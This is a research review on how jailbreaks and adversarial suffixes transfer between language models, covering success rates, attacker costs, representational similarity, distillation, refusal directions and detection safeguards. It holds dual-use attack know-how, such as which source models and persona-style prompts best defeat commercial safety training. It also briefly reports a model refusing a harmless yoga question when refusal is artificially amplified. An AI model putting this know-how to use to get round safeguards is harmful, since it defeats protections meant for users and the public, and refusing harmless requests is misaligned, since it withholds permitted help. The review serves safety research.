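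*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) describes a search that uses no gradients, only the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. The search can therefore combine source models that split text into different units, which is difficult for gradient methods. For each request, the researchers sent the target model up to 20 prompts that had already worked on the source models. They counted a success if a trained classifier judged any of the answers harmful. The table shows some of their results.

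| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 51.2% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3 | 51.2% | 14.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

No single set of source models achieved all three of the paper's headline figures, 82.9%, 22.0% and 51.2%. The 22.0%, for GPT-4 Turbo, comes from the last row of the table and the other two from the row above. An attacker who didn't know in advance which set suited which target would have to try both, at up to 40 prompts per request. The sample also seems to be small, because every percentage in the table matches a whole number of successes out of 41. With 41 requests, the improvement on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0% would be four more successes.

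Using several source models improved transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini, as it had for most targets in 2023. But on GPT-4 Turbo, using Llama 2 alone worked slightly better than combining it with Vicuna and Qwen.

Counting any success within 20 tries can also overstate how often a single try works. Given the 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate for a single try could be anywhere from 1.1%, if only one of the 20 prompts works on each vulnerable request, to 22%, if every prompt works on all of them. At the 5% risk of detection per try from the earlier example, an attacker has a 36% chance of making all 20 tries unnoticed. Nurlanov and colleagues also didn't test the filters around commercial products.

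No single source model seems to be best. *Snare* (2026) compares suffixes from three open models on a range of targets, including closed ones, and finds that those from Llama-3-8B transfer best. But in Nurlanov and colleagues' results, Llama 3 alone is no better a source than Llama 2 on any of the three commercial targets.

*Snare* also describes a defence that breaks transfer between two versions of the same model, using light fine-tuning designed to trap suffix searches. In all three model families tested, suffixes computed on the original model worked well on that model but failed on the fine-tuned version. A company that builds its product on an open-weight model could in principle use this defence to stop suffixes prepared on the public version from working on its product.

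Model size may also affect transfer within a family. The universal suffixes in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* transferred better to models of similar or smaller size than to larger ones. This is a disadvantage for an attacker who searches on a small model to save computation. Zou and colleagues, however, had found that suffixes from the smaller Vicuna model nearly always worked on the larger ones.

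### Transferring the search instead of the suffix

*Claudini* (2026) reports 100% success on a model that played no part in developing the attack, but what the researchers transferred was the search algorithm, not the suffixes themselves. They had AI coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, write and refine suffix searches using Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The agents' task was to make these models produce random strings, and it involved no harmful requests.

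The researchers then ran the finished algorithms on Meta-SecAlign, a Llama-based model trained to resist prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model should treat only as data. An attack succeeded if the model output one particular word instead of following the user's instruction. On 50 instructions, the best algorithm from Claude succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter version and 84% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter version. The best existing method, after automated tuning, succeeded 82% of the time against the larger version. The paper describes the target's family, Llama 3, as unrelated to the models used in development, although Llama 2 was one of them.

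In each case the algorithm computed a new suffix with full access to the target model's gradients. The 100% is therefore the success rate of direct attacks on an open-weight model, and the experiment did not measure how often a finished prompt works on another model.

The algorithms could still help someone who works offline, by finding suffixes that work on the source model more often or with less computation. It is doubtful that those suffixes would transfer more often. Zou and colleagues found that transfer improved during the first half of a search and then declined, even though the suffix's fit to its source models kept improving slightly. Nurlanov and colleagues found that longer suffixes did better on Llama 2 but worse on the commercial targets. Evidently, a suffix can become too specialised to its source. Ball and colleagues link transfer to how far a suffix shifts a model's internal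 activations away from refusal, rather than to fit.

### From particular pairs to a general rate

All the success rates these studies report for commercial models come from models released in 2023 or 2024. For slightly newer systems, Biswas and colleagues mention only "limited success" on GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Claude, without figures. Old results are a poor guide to current products, since suffixes almost always failed on Claude 2 in the same year that they worked on GPT-3.5. Meade and colleagues add that providers may have patched their models against known suffixes without announcing it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had the chance to do so, because Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with them before publishing.

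Within those limits, these experiments can show whether a particular suffix transfers between a particular pair of models. Transfer has occurred if a suffix computed on one model gets another to answer requests it refuses without the suffix, and the share of requests answered is a fair estimate for that suffix and that pair. Estimating a general rate would require a representative sample of suffixes, source models and target models, but the published figures mostly come from suffixes chosen through several rounds of selection. Researchers choose the best point in each search, and some then report only the best suffix or the best set of source models for each target.

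Choosing suffixes by how they perform on the source model doesn't bias the estimate for a real attacker, who can also discard failures in private. But an attacker can find out which of four suffixes works on GPT-4 only by trying them there, so the rate at which at least one of the four works is realistic only if all four tries are counted. An attacker couldn't plan on a result picked afterwards from many runs with the failures unreported.

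Meade and colleagues ask researchers to report results over a stated number of runs and a wide range of models. Their own study comes closest to this, with 63 suffixes from 21 source combinations, but it covers one search method and mostly small models. Its results of zero also don't rule out transfer. Three suffixes tried on 25 requests make 75 attempts. If those attempts were independent, a true success rate of almost 4% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. At that rate, an attacker with 20 equally resistant targets could expect 0.8 successes, slightly more than from the direct attack with a 75% success rate in the earlier example.

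## Whether similar models fall to the same prompts

The suffix experiments mostly test prompts from a few source models on a few targets, so they can't show why a prompt works on one target and fails on another. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), the published version of their 2025 paper, Angell, Brinkmann and He tested the same prompts on 20 models and compared every pair. They argue that jailbreaks transfer between models that represent text internally in similar ways.

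### Twenty models, one set of prompts

The 20 models are all open-weight and range from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Seven belong to Meta's Llama 3 family, seven to Google's Gemma and six to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The 10,329 prompts come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that applies 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. Most of the strategies reword, reframe or encode the request, though at least two attach suffixes that other researchers had computed. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and the judge, another language model, scored the resulting answers, about two million in total.

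Repeated sampling mattered because, for nearly one prompt in five, the ten answers included both the lowest and highest possible scores. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that success rates were generally low and that ten answers are still far too few to catch rare failures.

Using each of the 20 models as a source for the other 19 gives 380 ordered pairs. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair of models, which leaves 190 results, 57 of them for pairs within a family. Averaging hides any difference between directions, such as the one Ball and colleagues found between Llama and Qwen.

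### How alike two models are

Each layer of a language model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations. Angell and colleagues compared two models by checking whether prompts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. They didn't compare the lists number by number because the lists may have different lengths and the same position can mean different things in each model.

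They gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the end of each one, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in that model. Representational similarity is the number of these neighbour links that two models share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

An invented example with four prompts and one neighbour each shows the calculation.

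| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
| Soup recipe | Bread recipe | Poem about soup |
| Poem about soup | Poem about rain | Soup recipe |
| Poem about rain | Poem about soup | Poem about soup |

Model A groups the prompts by form, while model B gives more weight to their subject. The bread recipe and the rain poem have the same neighbours in both models. Each model has four links, two of which are shared, so the similarity is the two shared links divided by the six different links, or 0.33.

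The real scores ran from about 0.15 to 0.6. A score of 0.15 means two models share about 26 of each prompt's 100 neighbours on average, and 0.6 means they share 75. Two models with unrelated activations would share about one, so even the least similar pairs had a lot in common.

The researchers measured similarity on harmless instructions so that the score wouldn't just reflect similar refusals. At the talk, a listener objected that refusal training would barely change how a model represents harmless prompts but completely change how it treats harmful ones. Angell accepted that such counterexamples could exist, but replied that this makes a correlation found with harmless prompts a stronger result. The reply is fair, but a high similarity score can't guarantee transfer. The defence in *Snare* comes close to a real counterexample, since light fine-tuning stopped suffixes computed on the original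 model from working.

Angell and colleagues also chose to measure similarity four-fifths of the way through the models' layers because that depth predicted transfer best. A depth fixed in advance would probably have given a slightly weaker correlation.

### Ranking prompts is different from counting successes

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues tested how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. They defined strength as the prompt's average score over ten answers, and counted a prompt as successful if the best of the target's ten answers scored at least 0.5. They measured how well strength predicted success using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed, with ties counting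 as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

The results ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9. No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Angell called the overall correlation loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 are that large. Those six form 15 pairs, three of which match one version of Llama's 70-billion-parameter model with another.

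A model similar to the target seems a safe choice for an attacker developing prompts, but a defender can't assume that a dissimilar model will resist them. This may be because every model receives a prompt as ordinary text, so the same prompt might work on two models for unrelated reasons. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) contrasts attacks on the input, which all models share, with attacks that act directly on one model's internal representations. The internal attacks jailbroke the language models they were built for but failed to transfer to others. Among models that process both images and text, they could transfer when the models' internal representations were closely enough aligned.

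AUROC is easy to mistake for a transfer rate. The table shows three hypothetical targets, each tested with the same 1,000 prompts. For simplicity, each prompt is either strong or weak on a given model, and 100 are strong on the source.

| Target | Prompts that work on it | Of those, strong on the source | AUROC | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 9% |
| Moderate | 100 | 83 | 0.91 | 83% |
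| Lax | 900 | 90 | 0.50 | 90% |

The strict and moderate targets have almost the same AUROC, but a prompt that works on the source is nine times as likely to work on the moderate target as on the strict one. Using 0.9 as the strict target's transfer rate in the payoff formula would overstate the expected gain tenfold.

The statistic is more relevant to the break-even rule, which depends on how many times more likely a tested prompt is to work than an untested one. That ratio is 9 for the strict target, 8.3 for the moderate one and 1 for the lax one, where testing on the source model is a waste of effort. But AUROC doesn't determine the ratio. For example, if half of all untested prompts work on a target, screening can at most double the success rate.

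### Making one model resemble another

Similarity might only be a proxy for whatever causes transfer, as Angell acknowledged. To test this, the researchers used a form of distillation to change how similar two models were. They trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to harmless requests, and mixed in some of the student's own refusals so that it wouldn't lose its safety training.

Distillation across families raised similarity in all three pairs tested. With a Qwen student and a Gemma teacher, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing 59. The other two pairs gained between 0.10 and 0.12. Distillation within a family had almost no effect on similarity, perhaps because those models were already about as similar as their capacities allowed.

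Transfer from student to teacher rose in all three pairs. For the fixed set of 10,329 prompts, it could rise only because a different selection of prompts counted as strong on the student after distillation. The teacher never changed, so each prompt worked exactly as well on it as before. Suppose 100 prompts are strong on the student and 60 of them work on the teacher. If distillation leads the student to refuse 20 of the prompts that fail on the teacher, the transfer rate rises from 60% to 75%, even though no prompt works better on the teacher.

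In one case, a Llama teacher resisted a persona prompt but its Qwen student did not. After distillation, the student resisted the prompt much better. When a listener asked whether this robustness came from the teacher or was a side effect of further training, Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to tell.

An attacker still benefits if the student becomes a better guide to what will work on the teacher. But the better evidence that distillation produces more transferable attacks comes from new suffixes that the researchers computed on each student before and after distillation. Suffixes from the distilled students transferred better in all three pairs, with larger relative gains for the bigger models. Transfer scores could still be low. For the largest pair, the chart of average scores on the teacher only goes up to about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

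Angell and colleagues write in the published abstract that distillation "systematically increases transfer", which is a strong claim for three pairs trained with one set of settings. An obvious control would be to train the same student for just as long on answers from an unrelated model. If transfer to the original teacher rose by the same amount, resemblance to that teacher wouldn't be the cause. Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different course, so the timing doesn't establish the cause either. Angell and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because they measured similarity at only one layer.

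In the payoff formula, distillation raises the fixed cost F in the hope of raising the transfer rate t. The attacker has to send the target many queries, but these are harmless and so less likely to get an account banned. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should supplement the safeguards trained into a model with separate classifiers that they can inspect and upgrade.

### Personas and ciphers

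Some prompts transfer better than others, even between the same two models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports, as a qualitative pattern, that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers. Its explanation is that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models.

Angell's talk included figures for one famous persona prompt, in which the model plays an amoral chatbot. It worked extremely well on between three and six of the 20 models, including the Gemma 2 models and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, where its average strength was almost 0.9. It was weak on the rest. If an attacker developed it on one of the vulnerable models, it would therefore work extremely well on only two to five of the other 19, or 11% to 26%. Angell chose this example because its success varied more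 between models than any other prompt's, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a persona can be among the most successful jailbreaks and still fail on most models.

Angell also uses "persona" broadly, to include prompts that another language model has rewritten to sound authoritative or educational. Angell calls this whole group the most common and most successful kind of attack.

Ciphers can fail without a refusal because the model misreads the request. One strategy in the benchmark deletes the vowels from a request. In Angell's example, the model misread a request for malware that controls another computer and explained an ordinary remote-login tool. The judge rightly scores such an answer as useless, but the answer doesn't show whether the model would have refused a request it understood.

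Much of the gap between personas and ciphers could arise because models struggle to decode ciphers, rather than because of quirks in how models represent text. If so, ciphers should transfer better to more capable models, at least until safety training catches up, whereas the target's capability should matter less if ciphers depend on those quirks. Comparing cipher success across model sizes, using only requests that each model can decode, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

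Lin et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, attribute the limited transfer of adversarial suffixes to overfitting to the source model. If so, transfer works worst for attackers who rely on gradients, even though they need it most.

### Which kind of likeness matters

Models from the same company tend to share training data, architecture and ancestry, so comparing existing models can't easily show which of these makes prompts transfer between them. Distillation is the only possible cause that researchers have deliberately varied across model families, and that test lacked a control. Studies of fine-tuned versions of one model partly isolate the effect of shared ancestry. The effects of shared data, family and size remain confounded, and architecture has hardly varied.

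Angell found that pairs of models from the same family were more similar than pairs from different families, and suggested that common training data or distillation between family members might explain it. *One Leak Away* (2025) narrows the possibilities by examining models fine-tuned from the same Llama 2 chat model, which keeps the architecture, size and original training constant. Simple classifiers used the original model's activations to predict which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version they hadn't seen, with accuracy of around 75% or higher. The usefulness of that accuracy depends on how many of the jailbreaks transferred, because if seven in ten did, guessing "yes" every time would score 70%.

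Fine-tuned models therefore seem to inherit some of their parent model's weaknesses, which matters to the many companies that build products on open-weight models. The *Snare* defence showed that this isn't inevitable.

Nobody has done the equivalent test for shared data by training otherwise identical language models on overlapping and separate text. The nearest evidence is still Papernot and colleagues' work on handwritten digits, where networks shared many weaknesses even though they were trained on separate examples from the same collection. Large language models may also be trained on different examples from a common source, because their developers draw on much of the same public text.

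A larger study suggests that model family is a poor substitute for measuring similarity directly. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared 79 models using only their answers, which let them include closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and treated two models as close if they answered the same prompts similarly.

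They then predicted a new model's attack success rate by combining the rates of its closest neighbours with a few direct tests. With only two test prompts, this method was at least as accurate as using the average for other models from the same provider. Harmless prompts were about as useful for finding a model's neighbours as a typical category of harmful ones, which fits Angell and colleagues' decision to measure similarity on harmless text.

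Helm and colleagues predicted how many attacks would work on a model, but not which ones. Two models could each be vulnerable to half of all prompts without sharing any of them. The result supports the idea that similar models are about equally vulnerable. Reliable transfer in both directions requires that, but it also requires mostly the same prompts to work on both models.

They also tested whether defences transfer. Each defence was an example of a refused attack, placed before the user's prompt. They found the best example for one model and tried it on others. It generally helped less the further away the other model was. Borrowing a defence from the closest model worked 2% better than borrowing one from a model by the same provider, a small but statistically significant difference. Choosing the source model by provider or size was no better than choosing at random. These results relied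 on phrase matching to judge success, and a defence may transfer for different reasons from an attack.

The evidence on size is otherwise mixed. Similarity predicted transfer better among Angell and colleagues' larger models, and distillation improved transfer most in the largest pair. When asked, Angell guessed that the student's size mattered more than the teacher's, but the three distillation experiments varied both sizes and the model families, so they can't isolate the effect of either size. Meade and colleagues could not reliably transfer suffixes between two sizes of Llama 2, but this is weak evidence about size because many of the suffixes barely worked on the model they were developed on.

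Architecture is the least tested of the candidates. Angell and colleagues tested 20 models, all text-only transformers that generate text in the same basic way, so the study can't show what would happen with a different design. Similarity seems to matter for some models that also accept images. In research on image jailbreaks listed by MATS, a research and education programme, attacks transferred better to a particular target when the researchers computed them on larger groups of highly similar models.

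### Vicuna and the GPT models

Zou and colleagues suggested in 2023 that suffixes developed on Vicuna worked on GPT models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. The distillation experiments make this more plausible, since prompts developed on a student model can transfer better to its teacher after the student is trained on the teacher's answers. However, none of the teachers was a GPT model.

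We can test the idea with a source model that didn't learn from ChatGPT. Llama 2 is a reasonable choice because Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama model, while Meta trained Llama 2's chat version largely on examples and ratings from its own annotators. Suffixes from the two models did almost equally well on GPT-3.5 in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, and those from Llama 2 did better in Nurlanov and colleagues' experiment. Learning from ChatGPT is therefore not necessary for transfer to GPT-3.5, and it gave Vicuna no overall advantage.

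Training on ChatGPT's outputs might still have made Vicuna a better source of prompts for attacking GPT models. Llama 2 is much harder to attack than Vicuna, so a prompt that breaks Llama 2 may be stronger, and this could hide a benefit from Vicuna's training. Comparing the two sources across several targets partly avoids this problem. In Nurlanov and colleagues' results, prompts from Vicuna succeeded 75% as often as prompts from Llama 2 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 67% as often on GPT-4 Turbo, but only 15% as often on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is the pattern to expect if Vicuna's training helped against GPT models in particular.

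The numbers behind it are small. The sample was probably 41 requests, which would mean that Vicuna's suffixes succeeded twice on Gemini and Llama 2's succeeded 13 times. The 2023 results also count against it, since Vicuna's suffixes did nearly as well on Google's PaLM 2 as on GPT-3.5, although each prompt had eight chances to succeed on PaLM 2. A convincing test would fine-tune copies of one base model on answers from different companies' chatbots, then check whether prompts developed on each copy transfer best to the chatbot it learned from.

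### Using transfer to catch attacks

Defenders can also use transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, May 2026) proposes sending each prompt to a small model before the main one. The small model drafts several answers, and an existing safety filter reads the prompt together with the drafts. If the drafts look harmful, the system refuses without running the main model.

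The design relies on attacks transferring from large models to small ones, whereas attackers usually transfer them from small to large. Cai and colleagues generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three open-weight models, two of which had at least 70 billion parameters, and tried them on six small models with between 125 million and one billion parameters. Transfer rates varied, but the share of unsafe drafts differed enough to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones.

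The share of drafts that are harmful is more useful than whether any draft is. Suppose 10% of a small model's drafts are unsafe when it answers a jailbreak, and 1% when it answers a harmless prompt. With 35 drafts, at least one will be unsafe for 97% of jailbreaks, but also for 30% of harmless prompts. A filter triggered by a single unsafe draft would therefore be unusable, but one that required several could separate the two groups fairly well.

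Cai and colleagues compared their system with Meta's Llama Guard 2 filter, used in two ways. When the filter read only the prompt, it caught 71.6% of one type of automated attack on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Having it read drafts as well reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4% across two types of attack. If that reduction is relative, an average improvement would lower the miss rate in the Llama example from 28.4% to about 19%.

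When the filter instead read the prompt and the main model's finished answer, the draft system missed 17.38% fewer attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 44.65 points. Since a reduction can't exceed 100%, such a wide spread around a small average almost certainly means the draft system did worse in some settings. It had a clearer advantage in speed, cutting response time by 97.07% for the large Llama.

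All three arrangements classified 98% of harmless prompts correctly, so the drafts added no false alarms on average, and they delayed answers to harmless prompts by only 0.59%. Wrongly flagging the other 2% would still be a burden for a popular product. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the system catches 80% of attacks, out of a million prompts it blocks 800 attacks and about 20,000 harmless requests, so roughly 96% of its refusals are mistakes. A provider might prefer to send suspicious prompts for a slower check instead of refusing them.

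Such a safeguard would make wide transfer a disadvantage for attackers, because a prompt that works on almost every model is also likely to work on the draft model and be detected. Attackers would need prompts that work on the main model but fail on the small draft model. Ciphers are an obvious candidate, since a large model may be able to decode a request that a small one can't.

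## What measurements inside models show about why prompts transfer

Comparing whole models shows which pairs tend to share weaknesses, but not how a prompt affects a model internally. With an open-weight model, researchers can study this by comparing the activations for the same request with and without a jailbreak. Most of this work builds on the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers.

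### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave 13 open-weight chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. For each model, they averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a direction. They did this at every layer and at several positions just after the request, then kept the direction that best controlled refusals on a separate set of requests.

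If activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, harmful requests might average (6, 5) and harmless ones (2, 2). The refusal direction would then be (6 − 2, 5 − 2), or (4, 3), which has length 5. A request's position along it would be 4 times its first number plus 3 times its second, all divided by 5. The table shows this calculation for one harmful request and two invented suffixes.

| Input | Activations | Position along refusal direction |
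|---|---|---|
| Average harmful request | (6, 5) | 7.8 |
| Average harmless request | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| The request alone | (7, 4) | 8 |
| The request with suffix 1 | (2, 4) | 4 |
| The request with suffix 2 | (10, 0) | 8 |

Both suffixes move the request's activations by 5 units. Suffix 1 moves them 4 units back along the refusal direction, so they end up closer to the average for harmless requests than to the average for harmful ones. Suffix 2 moves them at right angles to that direction, so the model is as likely to refuse as before, if refusal depends only on this direction.

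Arditi and colleagues changed the direction to show that it affects behaviour. When they erased it from the activations, the models answered harmful requests they had previously refused. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The models ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

Another test added one adversarial suffix to 128 harmful requests on the smallest Qwen model. The suffix reduced the requests' position along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. This shows that not just any added text has this effect, but the test covered only one suffix on one model.

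A single direction only approximates how a model represents refusal. After that direction was erased, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without its standard system message and 22.6% with the message. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Erasing the direction therefore doesn't remove everything that can produce a refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that, in three models, the best single direction captures between 73.5% and 79.7% of the set of directions linked to refusing harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that different categories of refusal have different directions with a shared core.

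It's also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites work by Zhao and colleagues that separates harm from refusal. In that work, a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

### What predicts a successful suffix

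Ball and colleagues, in their study of suffix transfer, tested whether movement along the refusal direction predicts success. They used four open models and 100 harmful requests, and computed 100 suffixes for each request, or 10,000 per model. Write v for the refusal direction, a for the activations of a request alone and a′ for its activations with a suffix. The three main features are:

refusal connectivity = a · v

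suffix push = a · v − a′ · v

orthogonal shift = length of the part of a′ − a at right angles to v

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the plain request points towards refusal, and suffix push measures how much of that the suffix removes. In the example, suffix 1 has a push of 4 and an orthogonal shift of 3, and suffix 2 has a push of 0 and an orthogonal shift of 5. (The published formula doesn't divide by the length of v, which would make the first push 20, but the researchers put all features on a common scale before comparing them.)

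They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't computed for, which gave 990,000 results per model. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which attempts succeeded. The table shows the regression's coefficients, each of which is the change in the log-odds of success when one feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages.

| Feature | Qwen 2.5 (3B) | Vicuna (13B) | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
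|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation the features explain | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Suffix push was the strongest predictor of success on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more. On Qwen, its coefficient was 3.05, which means that raising the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 21. For a typical request and suffix, the fitted model implies that this raises the chance of success from about 3% to 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same change raises it from 0.14% to only 0.41%.

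On every model, similarity of meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in how well a suffix computed for one worked on the other. An attacker therefore can't assume that a suffix computed for a request about malware will work on other requests about malware, or that it will fail on unrelated ones.

These are correlations, and a strong push could be a by-product of whatever makes a suffix work. Ball and colleagues therefore ran two interventions. First, they reworded requests to change their refusal connectivity. This had the expected effect, but only weakly, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Second, they altered the suffix search to favour a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the best of six settings raised the attack success rate from 1.38% to 2.14%, but the two strongest settings lowered it. The improvement supports a causal role for push, although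 picking the best of six settings afterwards probably exaggerates the size of the gain.

The results above cover only transfer to other requests on the same model. For transfer between models, the regression used only 9,900 results in each direction between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. For prompts transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, push and refusal connectivity mattered about equally, with coefficients of 1.34 and −1.26. In the other direction, no feature was a significant predictor, probably because so few attempts succeeded.

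### Does a tougher source model make better suffixes?

Llama 3.2 resists suffixes much better than Qwen does, and suffixes computed on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen far more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues map the individual successes but don't give percentages. This difference suggests that attackers may benefit from developing prompts on the best-defended open model available, since a suffix that beats strong safety training should also beat weak training.

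The comparison can't establish that rule, because reversing the direction changes the target as well as the source. If suffixes from any source worked 20% of the time on Qwen and 1% of the time on Llama 3.2, transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen would be 20 times as common as the reverse, even though the two models were equally good sources. A fair test compares sources on the same target, as the earlier comparisons of Llama 2 with the less resistant Vicuna do. Llama 2 was the better source in Nurlanov and colleagues' results, but not clearly better in Biswas and colleagues' results.

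A tougher source also makes each working prompt more expensive, because more searches fail. In the earlier example, a working prompt costs $20 to develop and $1 to try, and transfers 15% of the time. A tougher source that doubled that rate would be the better choice only if a working prompt cost less than $41 to develop.

The asymmetry is more discouraging for someone attacking a commercial product that is better defended than any open model. Every available source model is then weaker than the target, as Qwen was in the transfers to Llama 3.2, which rarely worked. But that result comes from only one of the six possible pairs of the four models, and the two models in that pair have just one and three billion parameters.

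### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

Suffixes are only one kind of jailbreak. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) asked whether personas, encodings and other strategies change a model's activations in the same way. For each type, they subtracted the average activations for plain harmful requests from the average for the same requests with the jailbreak, and called the result a jailbreak vector.

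The 2024 version of their study covers 25 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The vectors for effective types mostly had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions would usually have a similarity close to 0.

The researchers then took successful jailbreaks of one type and subtracted another type's vector while the model processed them. This cut the average success rate from 100% to below 14% for every vector on every model, and often to zero. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left it between 57% and 71%. Even the vector from nonsensical suffixes blocked jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests had the opposite effect. The larger Vicuna then gave harmful answers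 to between 34% and 83% of requests, compared with 3% for a random vector.

This is good interventional evidence that the vectors share something that controls refusal, but it doesn't show that the jailbreaks all work in the same way. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse a question about yoga by adding the refusal direction, so subtracting a jailbreak vector might restore refusals no matter how the jailbreak had bypassed them.

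Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery also tested whether jailbreaks work by weakening the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Successful jailbreaks did usually weaken this signal, but the amount didn't match how well they worked. One persona prompt succeeded on 96.88% of requests to Qwen while weakening the signal relatively little. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational and suggest that some jailbreaks may work even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

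*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) found evidence that different jailbreaks work through different mechanisms. It trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed, then tested them on a type of attack left out of training. Average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. The two results are compatible if jailbreaks affect different features of a prompt but eventually suppress refusal in a similar way.

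Even if prompts share a mechanism within one model, a prompt transfers only if the same text also triggers that mechanism in the target. Cristofano (2026) reports in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* that, in eight pairs of models, refusal structure corresponded closely enough that an intervention derived from one model weakened refusals in the other.

### Suffixes that fit their source too closely

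Suffixes also change which parts of a prompt the model uses. In Arditi and colleagues' Qwen experiment, the components that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful request, but adding the suffix shifted their attention to the suffix. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) finds that this effect is stronger for suffixes that work on more requests.

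Lin et al. argue that the distraction often fails to carry over to another model. They asked models to complete a sentence about a prompt's intent. They then removed one word or word fragment at a time from the prompt and measured its importance by how much the prediction changed. In their worked example, a suffix computed on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 accounted for 63% of the total importance on that model, but only 35% on the 13-billion-parameter version. The larger model gave more weight to the harmful words and refused.

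Lin et al. attribute this to overfitting, in which the search exploits quirks of the source model that other models don't share. The table gives some of their transfer results for suffixes and for ordinary-language prompts refined by an automated method. Both kinds came from the smaller Llama 2.

| Target | Suffixes | Ordinary-language prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B) | 1.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.7% | 67.3% |
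| Vicuna (13B) | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 85.6% |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 72.1% |

These rates rely on phrase matching, so they overstate how much harmful help the models gave. A language model rated GPT-4's answers to the suffix attacks at 1.80 on average, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

Transfer must depend on how well the target resists attacks in general, as well as on overfitting. If suffixes failed only because they were overfitted to their source model, they should do best on the model most like it. But they did worst on the larger Llama 2, which shares a developer and safety training with the source, and far better on Vicuna. The main divide is not between open and proprietary models either, since suffixes worked more often on GPT-4 than on either Llama target.

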